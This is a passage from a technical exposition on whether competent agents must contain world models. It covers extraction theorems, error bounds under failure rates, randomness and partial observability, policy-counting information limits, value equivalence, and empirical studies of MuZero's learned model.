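Write k\* for the threshold at which the agent first chooses "at most k". It satisfies the upper inequality at k\* and the lower one at k\* − 1, and together these give

P(X ≤ k\*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k\*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

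For a perfect agent, the right-hand side is a half, so at least half of the probability lies at or below k\* and at least half lies at or above it. This makes k\* a median. The median of a binomial distribution is always within one success of the mean, Np, so k\*/N is within 1/N of p. For an agent with δ = 0.5, the right-hand side is a third. Then k\* need not be the median, but at least a third of the probability must still lie at or below it and at least a third at or above it.

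Each try has two sub-goals, first to be on A and go forward, and then to land on B or somewhere else. The opening action adds one more, so a goal with N tries has depth 2N + 1. Ten tries require an agent that is competent at depth 21, and 100 tries require depth 201. The number of sequences in a goal can also be large. "At most 7 successes in ten tries" covers 968 sequences of sub-goals, one for each allowed order of successes and failures, and the agent may fulfil any of them.

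Richens and colleagues state the theorem for agents that are competent at every goal up to a given depth, but the proof uses far fewer goals. For each transition probability, it uses about as many goals as there are tries.

### How large the error can be

With n as the goal depth, the theorem guarantees that

|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The formula comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie more than a given number of standard deviations from the average. Because a substantial share of the probability lies on each side of the switch, the switch can't be more than 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from the average. For δ = 0.5, this limit is 1.41. The number of successes in ten tries has a standard deviation of 1.45, so the switch is within 2.05 successes of the average, and the estimate is within 0.205 of the true value.

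This bound is generous. Richens and colleagues use it with an estimate that divides k\* by the number of tries without subtracting the half, so the three possible estimates in the example become 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the worst error is only 0.1. They also derive a sharper result for agents that are nearly perfect at deep goals, where the error has one part proportional to δ/√n and another proportional to 1/n.

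The general bound goes to zero as depth increases, for any failure rate below 1. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, says that the error shrinks "even for agents that usually fail". This is correct but easy to misread, because such agents must still meet a minimum standard on every goal. With a failure rate of 0.99 and goals with 10,000 tries, the observer can still find p to within 0.05. The robot may have only a hundredth of the best possible chance of reaching a goal, but it must have at least that hundredth on every goal. At k = 5,000, for instance, "at most 5,000 successes" is so unlikely that the robot must never choose it. A robot that always went forward first, whatever the threshold, would do so badly at the lowest thresholds that its failure rate would be almost exactly 1, and the bound would be useless.

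Unlikely transitions are harder to recover because the bound limits absolute error. An error of 0.01 matters little for a probability of 0.7, but it is as large as a probability of 0.01. Suppose that going forward from B sends the robot back to A once in a hundred times. In ten tries, there is a 0.90 chance that this never happens, so even a perfect robot chooses "at most 0" straight away, just as it would if the event were impossible, and the observer records a probability of zero. With ten tries, the same happens for every probability below about 0.067. On goals of this form, a one-in-a-hundred event first affects a perfect robot's choices at 69 tries, or depth 139.

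An agent with limited depth, or with any failure rate above zero, may therefore never have learned some of the rare transitions. Richens and colleagues expect this, since an agent of limited skill can get by with a model of the common ones. The rare transitions could still be important, because a machine's rare failures are often its most expensive. The theorem also doesn't cover failures that the agent can't recover from, since it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other.

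### A simpler set of goals

Richens and colleagues give a second procedure that is easier to use but has weaker error bounds. The observer first offers a choice between one success and one failure. If the robot chooses the success, the observer infers that p is probably at least a half. The observer then offers ten successes in a row against k failures in a row, and raises k until the robot switches to the successes.

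For the three-tile robot, ten successes in a row have a chance of 0.028. One failure has a chance of 0.3, two in a row 0.09 and three in a row 0.027. A perfect robot therefore prefers the failures at k = 1 and k = 2, and switches at k = 3. The observer takes the point halfway between 2 and 3 and solves

p^10 = (1 − p)^2.5

which gives 0.72. With 100 successes in a row, the switch comes at k = 30 and the estimate is 0.701.

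Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that goals with only two sequences are enough to recover the transition function. Each alternative is a single sequence instead of a list of hundreds. For a deterministic agent with a failure rate below a half, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the general bound.

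The disadvantage is that success becomes extremely rare. The chance of 100 successes in a row is about three in ten thousand trillion. The failure rate is still well defined, but nobody could measure it by watching the agent. It is also hard to see how an agent could learn by trial and error to choose correctly between such alternatives, when it would almost never succeed at either. The original procedure doesn't have this problem, because one of its two alternatives always has at least a 50% chance of success.

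### Testing the procedure on agents with a known model

Richens and colleagues tried the second procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead from a given state to at most five others. They trained agents on random walks of between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length, and queried them with goals of depth 10 to 600. The table gives the mean error of the recovered probabilities for some of these settings.

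| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.045 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

The error falls from 0.171 to 0.031 as training and depth increase, but increasing depth beyond about 200 makes almost no difference.

These agents were model-based, meaning that each learned a model of the world from its random walk and used it to plan. To choose between the goals of n successes in a row and m failures in a row, an agent calculated pⁿ and (1 − p)ᵐ from its own estimate of p and chose the goal with the higher probability. The extraction procedure used only these choices, but it in effect inverted the calculation to recover the agent's stored estimate of p.

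The error probably levels off because, once the goals are deep enough, the observer can recover the agent's stored probabilities almost exactly, and the remaining error comes from the agent's own estimates. A walk of 10,000 steps gives an agent an average of about 100 tries of each action in each state, and a frequency from 100 tries is typically off by a few hundredths.

The experimenters built a model into the agents, so the experiment gives no evidence that an agent must acquire one to become competent. It also can't separate the two quantities that the theorem connects, success at deep goals and the accuracy of the recovered probabilities, because longer training improved the stored model, which improved both. The experiment does show that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices alone when the agent has one, which makes it a reasonable first test of the method.

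In the experiment, the agents had a failure rate of 1 on some goals at every length of training and every depth. The theorem guarantees nothing about such agents, because a single complete failure makes the bound infinite. The recovered probabilities were still accurate as long as the average failure rate was low. Their mean error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04. In practice, the procedure may therefore not need an agent to be competent at every goal.

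Later experiments have only partly filled the gap. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related procedure in a world of the same size, but its agents also planned on models they had built from random walks. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, including Richens, 2026) studied model-free agents whose Q-values estimate the future reward for each action in each state under each goal.

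An action's score is the average value of the states it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities, so it contains some information about those probabilities. Suppose that, under some goal, arriving on A is worth 0.5 to the three-tile robot, arriving on B is worth 1, and going forward from A scores 0.85. If going forward can lead only to A or B, and p is the probability of arriving on B, then 0.5 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 0.85, so p is 0.7. One equation isn't enough when an action could lead to many states, but each further goal supplies another. Letcher and colleagues prove that, in a finite world with chance in it, the scores determine the whole transition function if there are at least as many suitable goals as states.

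In practice, fewer goals were often enough. In a small maze of four rooms, one goal gave a nearly perfect model when every move worked as intended, but it took 4 when there was a wind and 20 when the agent could be teleported. Agents controlling a simulated robot arm were trained on just four goals, all about the arm's position, yet the model recovered from them was also accurate about velocities. Policies trained entirely inside that model did nearly as well as possible on velocity goals the original agents had never seen.

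This is much better evidence that agents can acquire a model without anyone building one in. But Letcher and colleagues read the agents' scores directly, and scores give more information than choices. An observer who sees only that the robot prefers forward to back learns which score is higher, but not that it is 0.85. Their results therefore support the conclusion of Richens and colleagues but do not test the same method.

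### Are the goals just questions about probabilities?

Nobody would normally tell a robot to go forward and then slip at least three times in ten, or else to go back and then slip less often. This goal looks like an indirect way of asking whether p is high or low, since the robot can reach it reliably only by answering correctly. The theorem then seems to show only that an agent must have information about its world's probabilities if it correctly answers every question about them, which is hardly surprising.

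Later work largely supports this description of the goals. Lu and colleagues define a class of goals for which the best possible chance of success depends only on one transition probability, and they build their own method on goals of this kind. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) explicitly treats the alternatives as bets and relates them to established methods for eliciting people's probabilities. Cifuentes goes furthest, noting that because the goals have no deadline, an agent can act at random after its first action and still have the best possible chance of success, since it will eventually reach the right state and take the right action often enough. The agent only has to get the arithmetic right at the first step, so it could be perfect at these goals without being able to find its way anywhere.

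One reply is that the robot answers by acting, and then succeeds or fails. The theorem assumes only that the agent does well at goals of a certain kind, not that it can state a probability, understand the question or hold a belief. Relying on actions matters because a person or a language model can say "70%" and then act as though the figure were 20%. The result also covers agents whose builders tried to avoid giving them a model of the world.

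Ordinary goals often require an agent to compare probabilities of success. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a broken machine, which takes a series of steps that might each go wrong, or find an engineer. To choose well, it has to take into account which option is more likely to work. Cifuentes describes a row of five positions in which moves to the left and to the right succeed with different probabilities. The agent has to reach either end and then return to the middle in a single move, which is possible from both ends. The best policy is to use whichever direction works more often, so a perfect agent's choice reveals which probability is higher. The goals in the proof involve the same kind of bet, but add an adjustable threshold that makes it possible to estimate a probability as a number.

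These replies show that the theorem isn't empty, but it still doesn't apply to every agent that is good at ordinary tasks. Most goals reveal far less than the ones in the proof. The robot's success at eventually reaching C, for example, revealed nothing about p. Nayebi writes that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that are "never tested by the goals". The proof relies entirely on ten-try bets on every transition in the world, which "competent at every goal up to depth 21" includes even though the phrase sounds like a description of general ability.

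Whether extraction tells an observer anything new therefore depends largely on how they know that the agent is competent. If they find out by watching the robot attempt the goals, they will also see how often "forward" takes it from A to B, and can estimate the probability by counting. Lu and colleagues face a similar problem, because their method needs the true probability of a transition, or a good estimate of it, before it can certify that an agent is competent on the goals for that transition. Extraction would tell an observer something new if they had other grounds for trusting the agent on these goals, such as a long record on similar ones. But the conclusion about the model would then be only as secure as the assumption that the agent's skill carries over.

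## Does the result survive short horizons, random choices and hidden states?

The extraction theorem assumes an agent that pursues goals with many sub-goals, never chooses at random, meets a minimum standard on every goal and always sees the true state of its world. Few real agents meet all four conditions. Later results relax them, and each change affects what an observer can recover.

### Agents that look one step ahead

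The general error bound has n − 1 in its denominator, so it becomes infinite when the goal depth n is 1. This could mean that short-sighted agents need no world model, or only that the proof doesn't cover them. Richens and colleagues settle the question with a second theorem, which shows that even if an agent is perfect at every one-step goal, its choices put no limit on any transition probability.

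A one-step goal is to be in some set of states Y at the next step. A perfect agent in state s chooses an action that makes this most likely:

P(next state in Y | s, chosen action) ≥ P(next state in Y | s, any other action)

An observer can learn only these inequalities from the agent's choices. If the three-tile robot is on A and goes forward when its goal is to be on B next, the observer learns that forward leads to B at least as often as back does. But suppose the two actions have the same effects, and each leads from A to B with probability q. Every inequality then holds as an equality, whichever action the agent chose and whatever q is. The robot's choices fit q = 0.01 as well as q = 0.99, so no procedure can use them to narrow down the probability.

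This proof relies on ties, but knowing that the actions make a difference would hardly help an observer. Another world could follow the robot's true transition table one time in a hundred and otherwise move the robot to a tile picked by a fixed lottery that ignores its action. Every difference between the actions would shrink to a hundredth of its size but keep its sign, so a perfect one-step agent would make the same choices. If the lottery picks B one time in five, going forward from A leads to B with probability 0.205, and going back does so with probability 0.198. The robot still goes forward to reach B, so the observer can't tell whether that move succeeds with probability 0.205 or the true 0.7.

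One-step goals only compare one unknown probability with another. Even a single try from the extraction procedure avoids this problem. If the robot has to choose between "go forward now, then slip on the next try" and "go back now, then succeed on the next try", its choice shows whether p is above or below a half. That goal has depth three. The umbrella decision concerned only a single event, yet it revealed the probability of rain because the fee was a known number that could vary. Richens and colleagues conclude that world models become necessary only for goals with several steps. This is true of the goals they consider, but not of every short-sighted agent.

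### Agents that choose at random

Many training methods produce agents that choose actions partly at random. A single choice may be due to chance, so the observer has to present the same goal repeatedly and record how often the agent takes each action. Cifuentes extends the extraction theorem to these agents. The observer looks for the threshold k at which the agent goes from choosing "more than k" at least half the time to choosing "at most k" more than half the time, rather than for an outright switch from one action to another.

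An agent that chooses randomly can reveal less about its world model than a deterministic agent with the same failure rate. Suppose the robot has a failure rate of 0.2 and the goals have ten tries. At k = 7, "at most 7" has a chance of 0.617 and "more than 7" has a chance of 0.383. A deterministic robot must choose "at most 7", because 0.383 is less than four fifths of 0.617. A robot that chooses randomly may choose "more than 7" up to 53% of the time and still succeed often enough overall, so the option it chooses more often may be the less likely one.

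At a failure rate of 0.5, the random robot's choices need not reveal anything. Imagine that it tosses a fair coin to pick its first action and then pursues that alternative as well as possible. If one alternative has a chance F and the other 1 − F, its overall chance of success is

½F + ½(1 − F) = ½

This is true for every threshold and every value of p. The best possible chance is at most 1, so the robot always achieves at least half of it without any information about its world. A deterministic robot with the same failure rate can't choose at random, so its choices still narrowed p down. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below a half, and attributes this limit to the form of the goals, which always offer two alternatives. Other goals might allow a higher failure rate.

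With N tries and natural logarithms, the bound for random agents is

|estimate − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L / N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

As δ approaches a half, L grows without limit. For p = 0.7, 100 tries and δ = 0.2, L is 0.98 and the bound is about 0.08. For deterministic agents, the bound is √(p(1 − p)/(N(1 − δ))), or about 0.05. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so at moderate failure rates randomness mainly makes the constant larger. Cifuentes compares this with algorithms that use random choices to solve problems, such as testing whether a number is prime, and need less mathematical insight than deterministic methods do.

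### Agents that succeed at fewer goals, or only on average

The original theorem assumes that the agent is competent at an enormous number of goals. The number of possible sequences of sub-goals grows exponentially with depth, and a goal may list any set of these sequences as alternatives, so the number of goals grows exponentially with the number of sequences. Far fewer goals list only two sequences, and competence at those is enough for the result to hold for a deterministic agent with δ below a half.

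Cifuentes's proof uses the same kind of choice as the simpler extraction procedure, between r successes in a row and s failures in a row. If a perfect agent chooses the successes, then pʳ ≥ (1 − p)ˢ, and taking logarithms gives

r/s ≤ log(1 − p) / log p

If it chooses the failures, the inequality is reversed. So each choice shows whether the ratio on the right is above or below a known fraction. By keeping s at n and varying r from 0 to n, the observer can locate this ratio to within 1/n. (If p is above a half, successes and failures switch roles.) Converting the ratio back into a probability can magnify the error by a factor that grows like log n, which explains the (log n)/n in Cifuentes's bound.

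This method loses little accuracy when the agent is imperfect, because each extra success or failure that an alternative requires multiplies its probability by a constant. For the three-tile robot, ten successes in a row are about as likely as three failures in a row, but more than three times as likely as four. A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 may therefore choose either ten successes or three failures, but it must choose ten successes over four failures. Depending on its choice in the first comparison, the observer's estimate is either 0.72, the same as for a perfect robot, or 0.67.

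Even so, the agent must meet the standard on every goal in this smaller set, and a fixed standard becomes harder to meet as goals get deeper. Lu and colleagues consider deterministic agents that respond only to the present state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent is less than perfect, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it does worse. Shortfalls can compound. For example, an agent that reaches a sub-goal nine tenths as often as possible has only 0.35 of the best chance of reaching it ten times in a row, and 0.04 for thirty times in a row. The original bound goes to zero if depth increases while the failure rate stays fixed, but imperfect agents of this kind can't keep their failure rate fixed as depth increases.

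Nayebi replaces the standard for every goal with a limit on the average failure rate. The argument treats each choice between alternatives as a bet. Let the better bet have a chance of ½ + m and the worse one ½ − m, where m is the margin, and let w be the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. If it then carries out whichever alternative it has chosen as well as possible, its chance of success is

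(1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw

The best possible chance is ½ + m, so the failure rate on this goal is

δ = 2mw / (½ + m) = w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

Rearranging gives w = δ(1 + 2m)/(4m). For a margin of 0.25 and a failure rate of 0.1, w is 0.15. If the agent also makes mistakes after the first step, they account for part of the failure rate, so w can only be lower. A larger margin also lowers w. The next table applies the formula to the robot's ten-try goals, with a failure rate of 0.1 on each.

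| k | Better bet | Its chance | Margin | Highest possible chance of the worse bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | more than 5 | 0.850 | 0.350 | 0.12 |
| 6 | more than 6 | 0.650 | 0.150 | 0.22 |
| 7 | at most 7 | 0.617 | 0.117 | 0.26 |
| 8 | at most 8 | 0.851 | 0.351 | 0.12 |

When the margin is below about 0.026, an agent with this failure rate could make the worse bet every time, because the two bets are almost equally good.

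Nayebi's observer adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k" over all thresholds from 0 to N, subtracts a half and divides by N, instead of looking for a single switch. A perfect robot with ten tries chooses "more than k" at the seven thresholds from 0 to 6, which gives 0.65, the same as before. A mistake at one threshold moves this estimate by at most 1/N, whereas a mistake at a low threshold could end the search for a switch far too early.

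To bound the error, Nayebi chooses a cut-off margin γ between 0 and a half. The agent may do anything on bets with smaller margins, but these occur only at thresholds near the average number of successes. On the other bets, its failure rate limits how often it can be wrong. If δ̄ is the average failure rate over all transitions and thresholds, then

average error ≤ 2t × average of √(p(1 − p)/N) + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/N

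where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). With γ = 0.25, the factor 2t is 3.46 and 1/c is 1.5. An average failure rate of 0.1 therefore contributes 0.15 to the bound, and more tries do not reduce this contribution. This is a real limitation, because an agent can have a low average failure rate while being completely wrong about a few transitions, and asking it about deeper goals won't correct them.

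Those few transitions may be the only ones that matter. In the three-tile world, 16 of the 18 transition probabilities are 0 or 1, and bets on these are easy. The other two are the 0.7 chance of moving from A to B and the 0.3 chance of slipping. A robot that always made the worse bet on those two, and was perfect on everything else, would have an average failure rate of at most 0.11. But from its choices on ten-try goals, the observer would put the chance of moving from A to B at 0.35 instead of 0.7. The theorem helps to explain why Richens and colleagues could recover accurate models from agents that failed completely on some goals, but the observer can't tell from a low average which entries of the recovered table to trust.

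### Agents that cannot see the state

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn if it can't see the whole state of its world. Cifuentes proves that the bound for random agents holds unchanged, even for an agent that sees nothing. Suppose the robot's sensor gives the same reading on all three tiles. Because the goals have no deadline, the robot can still do as well as possible by moving at random after its first action. Each try takes it to B with probability 0.7 whether or not it knows where it is. Each alternative therefore has the same chance of success as it does for a robot that can see, and the robot's first action reveals just as much.

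Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive and traces it to the goals, which refer to the true tiles. The blind robot can therefore reach a goal without knowing it, and someone who can see the tiles has to judge whether it succeeded. The robot must also have learned about the 0.7 somehow, perhaps from a trainer who told it when it had succeeded. Its own sensor readings never vary, so if the goals referred only to those, a perfect robot would need to know nothing about the tiles. The lack of a deadline also matters, because with a penalty for taking longer, moving at random might no longer be the best policy, and Cifuentes warns that the theorem could then fail.

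Nayebi instead uses goals about observations, which, unlike Cifuentes's goals, never refer to anything hidden. After the agent has seen some history of observations and actions, a test specifies the actions it will take next and an event in what it will then observe, such as "go forward and see a bare floor". The agent bets for or against the event, then takes the actions and wins or loses the bet.

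Nayebi's main result here concerns memory. Suppose tiles A and B have the same carpet while C has a bare floor, so the sensor can't distinguish A from B. The robot starts on A, takes one action and then sees carpet. If it went back, it is certainly on A, and going forward next will never show a bare floor, so it should bet "no". If it went forward, it is on B with probability 0.7, and going forward again will show a bare floor with that probability, so it should bet "yes". A robot that has forgotten its last action must bet the same way in both cases, because its latest observation is the same. If it always bets "no", its failure rate is zero in the first case and 0.57 in the second, an average of 0.29, and any mixture of bets does worse. A robot with a lower average must therefore remember its last action, or something else that distinguishes the two cases.

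More generally, suppose two histories end in the same observation, but some event has a chance of at least ½ + γ after one and at most ½ − γ after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both has an average failure rate of at least c/2 on that pair, with c as before. If a share x of the pairs and tests in an evaluation are of this kind, and the agent's memory doesn't distinguish the two histories in each pair, its average failure rate over the evaluation is at least x × c/2. This holds for any kind of memory, but a low failure rate only requires the agent to keep distinctions that matter for the tests.

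### Why the hidden dynamics stay hidden

The carpeted robot only needs to know that the chance of seeing a bare floor is above a half, not that it is 0.7. Nayebi proves that an observer may be unable to recover the exact probability even from the agent's bets on every possible test. In the counterexample, a grey screen permanently turns white with probability r, or black otherwise, whatever the agent does. As long as r is above a half, the right bet is "yes" if the event includes the white outcome and "no" otherwise. Perfect agents in worlds where r is 0.6 and 0.9 therefore make identical bets on every test.

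The remedy is once again a price that varies. Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats this with K evenly spaced lotteries. The share of lotteries that the agent turns down is the estimate of the event's probability. With ten lotteries at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a perfect agent facing an event of probability 0.73 turns down the first seven, which gives 0.7. For imperfect and random agents,

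average squared error ≤ 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries and an average failure rate of 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.15. The event can be as simple as the next observation, so we can also estimate probabilities from the bets of an agent that looks only one step ahead.

In this way, the observer recovers a set of predictions about observations, which may be compatible with many hidden worlds. If tile B were two tiles that looked and behaved alike, the robot would have the same experiences as in a world with one, and no bet on its observations could distinguish the two worlds. Nayebi explains that when states are hidden, the chance of winning a bet is an average over all the hidden states the agent might be in, and different hidden dynamics can produce the same average. Cifuentes's observer can recover the true transition probabilities only because the goals already name the hidden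 states, so the observer must have a complete list of them from the start.

In some worlds, the observer can recover both separate predictions and a rule for updating them. Nayebi assumes that the probabilities of a few core tests determine those of all the others, and that each combination of action and observation changes them by a fixed linear rule. The observer can then solve for the rule, much as one solves simultaneous equations, using the agent's bets after enough sufficiently different histories. If the average failure rate is low enough and there are enough lotteries, the recovered rule is close to the true one. The observer can use it to simulate what the agent will observe, but it doesn't model the hidden states. Nayebi expects the assumptions to hold mainly in restricted settings that the observer can reset.

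*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about memory without using bets. The agent sees the current state but not which of several worlds it is in. Imagine two mazes with identical junctions, where the food is to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories at the junction in each maze. Suppose the two mazes are equally common, the agent always reaches the junction, there is no penalty for delay, and its total loss in each maze is at most a tenth of the loss from a wrong turn. Then somebody who could see only its memory at the junction could guess the maze correctly at least 90% of the time.

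The memory could still be a single bit meaning "turn left", so Yamin and colleagues say that their first theorem doesn't identify the transition probabilities. To recover them, they add goals whose values are averages of chosen features of the next state, and assume that the agent's memory is enough to predict these values for every action. They prove that the memory can then be decoded into approximate transition probabilities. This is correct but not very surprising. If one of the features is whether the next state is B, its average is the probability of moving to B, so the assumption already puts that probability in the memory.

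### Modules, moods and matching memories

Nayebi also draws conclusions about the structure of memory, but the proofs support weaker claims than the results' names suggest. The first is "informational modularity". If the tests fall into several groups, such as navigation and handling objects, an agent with a low average failure rate must remember the distinctions that matter in each group, unless the group is so rare that it barely affects the average. This doesn't show that the memory is divided into modules, because a single memory that mixes the groups together could keep the same distinctions.

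Another corollary covers worlds that switch between regimes. If the robot's wheels grip on dry days and slip on wet ones, the same bet may be right in one regime and wrong in the other. When the latest observation doesn't reveal the regime, a competent robot's memory has to distinguish them. Nayebi compares such lasting variables to emotions, which also influence behaviour across many tasks, but doesn't claim that the agent feels anything. The mathematics is the same as in the carpet example, with regimes in place of tiles, so the comparison to emotions is an interpretation rather than part of the proof.

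Nayebi's boldest corollary is that competent agents' memories converge. It applies to two agents that face the same tests and whose average failure rates approach zero. If neither keeps any distinction that the tests don't require, each memory state of one agent corresponds to exactly one memory state of the other, at least for the histories in the evaluation. As with Wentworth's note about the morning sky, the result depends heavily on the assumption of minimal memory. An agent that stored a photograph and one that stored a single word could make equally good bets, but many photographs would correspond to the same word. Even when the memories match, one may be a complicated recoding of the other, so a simple probe trained on one agent may not work on the other.

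## How much does success at only a few goals reveal?

The extraction results apply only to agents that can bet well on every transition in their world. Most real agents are good at far fewer things. A chess program only has to win at chess, and a robot vacuum cleaner only has to leave the floor clean. We can put an upper limit on how much such an agent's success reveals by counting the policies it could have.

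### Counting policies

Suppose a world has n states and m actions (in this section, n counts states rather than goal depth), and the agent always takes the same action in the same state. With m options in each of n states, there are mⁿ possible policies. An observer who learns the agent's whole policy for one goal therefore gains, on average, at most log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits of information about the world, whatever they believed beforehand. A bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

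The three-tile robot has eight possible policies, so its policy for one goal can reveal at most three bits. In the random world that Richens and colleagues used, with 20 states and 5 actions, the limit is about 46 bits. The transition function of that world has 2,000 entries, of which 1,900 can vary freely, because the probabilities for each state and action must add to 1. An observer would need the agent's policies for at least 41 separate goals to learn even one bit about each of those 1,900 entries.

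Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that an optimal policy reaches this limit. An observer who starts by treating all possible transition functions as equally likely gains exactly n log₂ m bits from learning which deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal. The result holds when each state has a fixed reward and the rewards are not all equal. The agent may maximize its long-run average reward, a total that discounts later rewards, or a total over a fixed number of steps (more than one, unless the agent might start anywhere).

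The proof works by relabelling actions. If the robot should go forward on all three tiles in one world, then swapping the effects of its two actions on A gives a world where it should go back on A and forward on B and C. Swaps like this pair off the possible worlds, so each of the eight policies is optimal in an equal share of them. Ties between policies have probability zero. Learning the optimal policy therefore cuts the possible worlds to an eighth, which is three bits of information.

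These bits are all comparisons. If the reward is for being on C, the observer learns that forward is better than back on each tile, but not that forward works from A seven times in ten. Each comparison rules out half of the possible worlds, but as with one-step goals, each individual probability could still be almost anything.

The proof works for any prior that treats the action labels as interchangeable, not only the uniform one. Real observers often know more about the actions. Someone who expects "forward" to move a robot towards C could have guessed the policy, and would learn less than three bits from it. Harwood and colleagues leave open what happens with nearly optimal policies, random ones and ones with memory. The information also depends on knowing that the policy is optimal. A toy car whose motor only runs forward follows the same policy as the robot. If we knew this policy was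 optimal, we would learn the same three bits about the tiles, but we wouldn't conclude that the car had a model of them.

### Different worlds with the same values

An agent that plans needs its model only to compare courses of action, so errors that don't affect the comparison do no harm. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a definition. Let v be a function that gives each state a value, such as the reward an agent can expect to collect from there. For a given policy, a model predicts the value of a state as

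expected reward now + γ × average of v over the possible next states

where γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same answer for every policy and function in those sets.

The next table compares the true results of going forward from A with the results a wrong model predicts. In task 1, A has a value of 0, B 0.5 and C 1. In task 2, B has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0.

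| Model | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average value, task 1 | Average value, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

In the wrong model, the robot never lands on B and sometimes jumps straight to C. This doesn't change the move's value for task 1, but it does for task 2, which reveals the error. Only the true probabilities give the right average for both tasks.

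Grimm and colleagues also show how quickly adding functions narrows down the possible models. For 20 states and 5 actions, with policies that together try every action in every state, k independent functions leave at most 100 × (20 − k) probabilities free. Ten functions leave at most 1,000, and 20 leave only the true model. But if the agent evaluates only one deterministic policy, the model can predict anything for the other four actions in each state, however many functions are used.

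Far fewer tasks can be enough if an action taken in a given state always has the same result. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite world of this kind, an agent's scores for one typical reward determine the whole transition function. Each state then has a different value, so an observer can match an action's score to the state it leads to. A maze where only the exit is rewarded is an exception, because places equally far from the exit have the same value. The result is consistent with the 46-bit limit, which applies to an agent's choices rather than its scores.

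Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) prove in *Proper Value Equivalence* that many different models can correctly predict the value of every policy for a single reward, and that planning with any of them produces an optimal policy in the real world. These models can differ over anything that has no effect on the reward, such as the background of an image. If the robot's camera also shows a wall clock, its model could have the clock running backwards. So an agent can perform a task perfectly, and know exactly how well every other policy would do, without having the right transition function.

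Such errors can even help when a model has limited capacity. In the 2020 experiments, models trained to predict values led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions, especially when the models were small. The tasks included a maze of four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. Training for success can therefore favour a model that is less accurate about the world as a whole.

### What MuZero's model gets right

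DeepMind's program MuZero is a well-studied example. It plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, as well as Atari video games, using a learned model instead of a built-in simulator. One network converts the board or screen into an internal state. Another takes an internal state and an action and predicts the next internal state and the reward. A third estimates the state's value and which actions are promising, and researchers call the estimate of promising actions the policy prior. Before each move, MuZero uses these networks to search through many simulated sequences of actions.

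MuZero's designers trained it to predict rewards, values and the moves its search would choose, but not what the next board or screen would look like. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under mild assumptions, this training reduces an upper bound on how far the model is from proper value equivalence. But reducing the bound doesn't guarantee that the error becomes small, and in later experiments it often didn't.

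*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. It compared the reward each agent's model predicted for a course of action with the reward those actions actually earned. For an agent's own policy, predictions over a few steps were almost perfect, but the errors grew as predictions extended to 10 steps for the pole and the lander and 5 for Breakout, the longest sequences the models were trained to predict.

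The models did worse on unfamiliar behaviour. When He and colleagues tried every sequence of eight actions with the pole and every sequence of four in the other two games, the model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. With the pole and the lander, models saved early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the rewards to differ much.

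To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues made the search rely on the model alone by removing the learned value estimates and then the policy prior, which favours familiar actions. The search still worked to some extent with the pole, though much less well than with the true dynamics. It failed completely with the lander and in Breakout. When they restored the prior, planning did better than the prior alone with the pole and the lander, but not in Breakout. The prior evidently keeps the search near actions for which the model is fairly accurate. MuZero's good play is therefore evidence about its model along the paths it usually takes, and much weaker evidence about its model elsewhere in the game.

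Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, studied what MuZero's imagined states contain by training it together with a decoder, a network that turns internal states back into pictures. They used two board games and three Atari games. In 9×9 Go and in Gomoku, where the aim is to get five stones in a row, the decoded boards were accurate for a few imagined moves and blurry after 20. The Atari pictures deteriorated sooner. In Gomoku, the search also included illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after a win.

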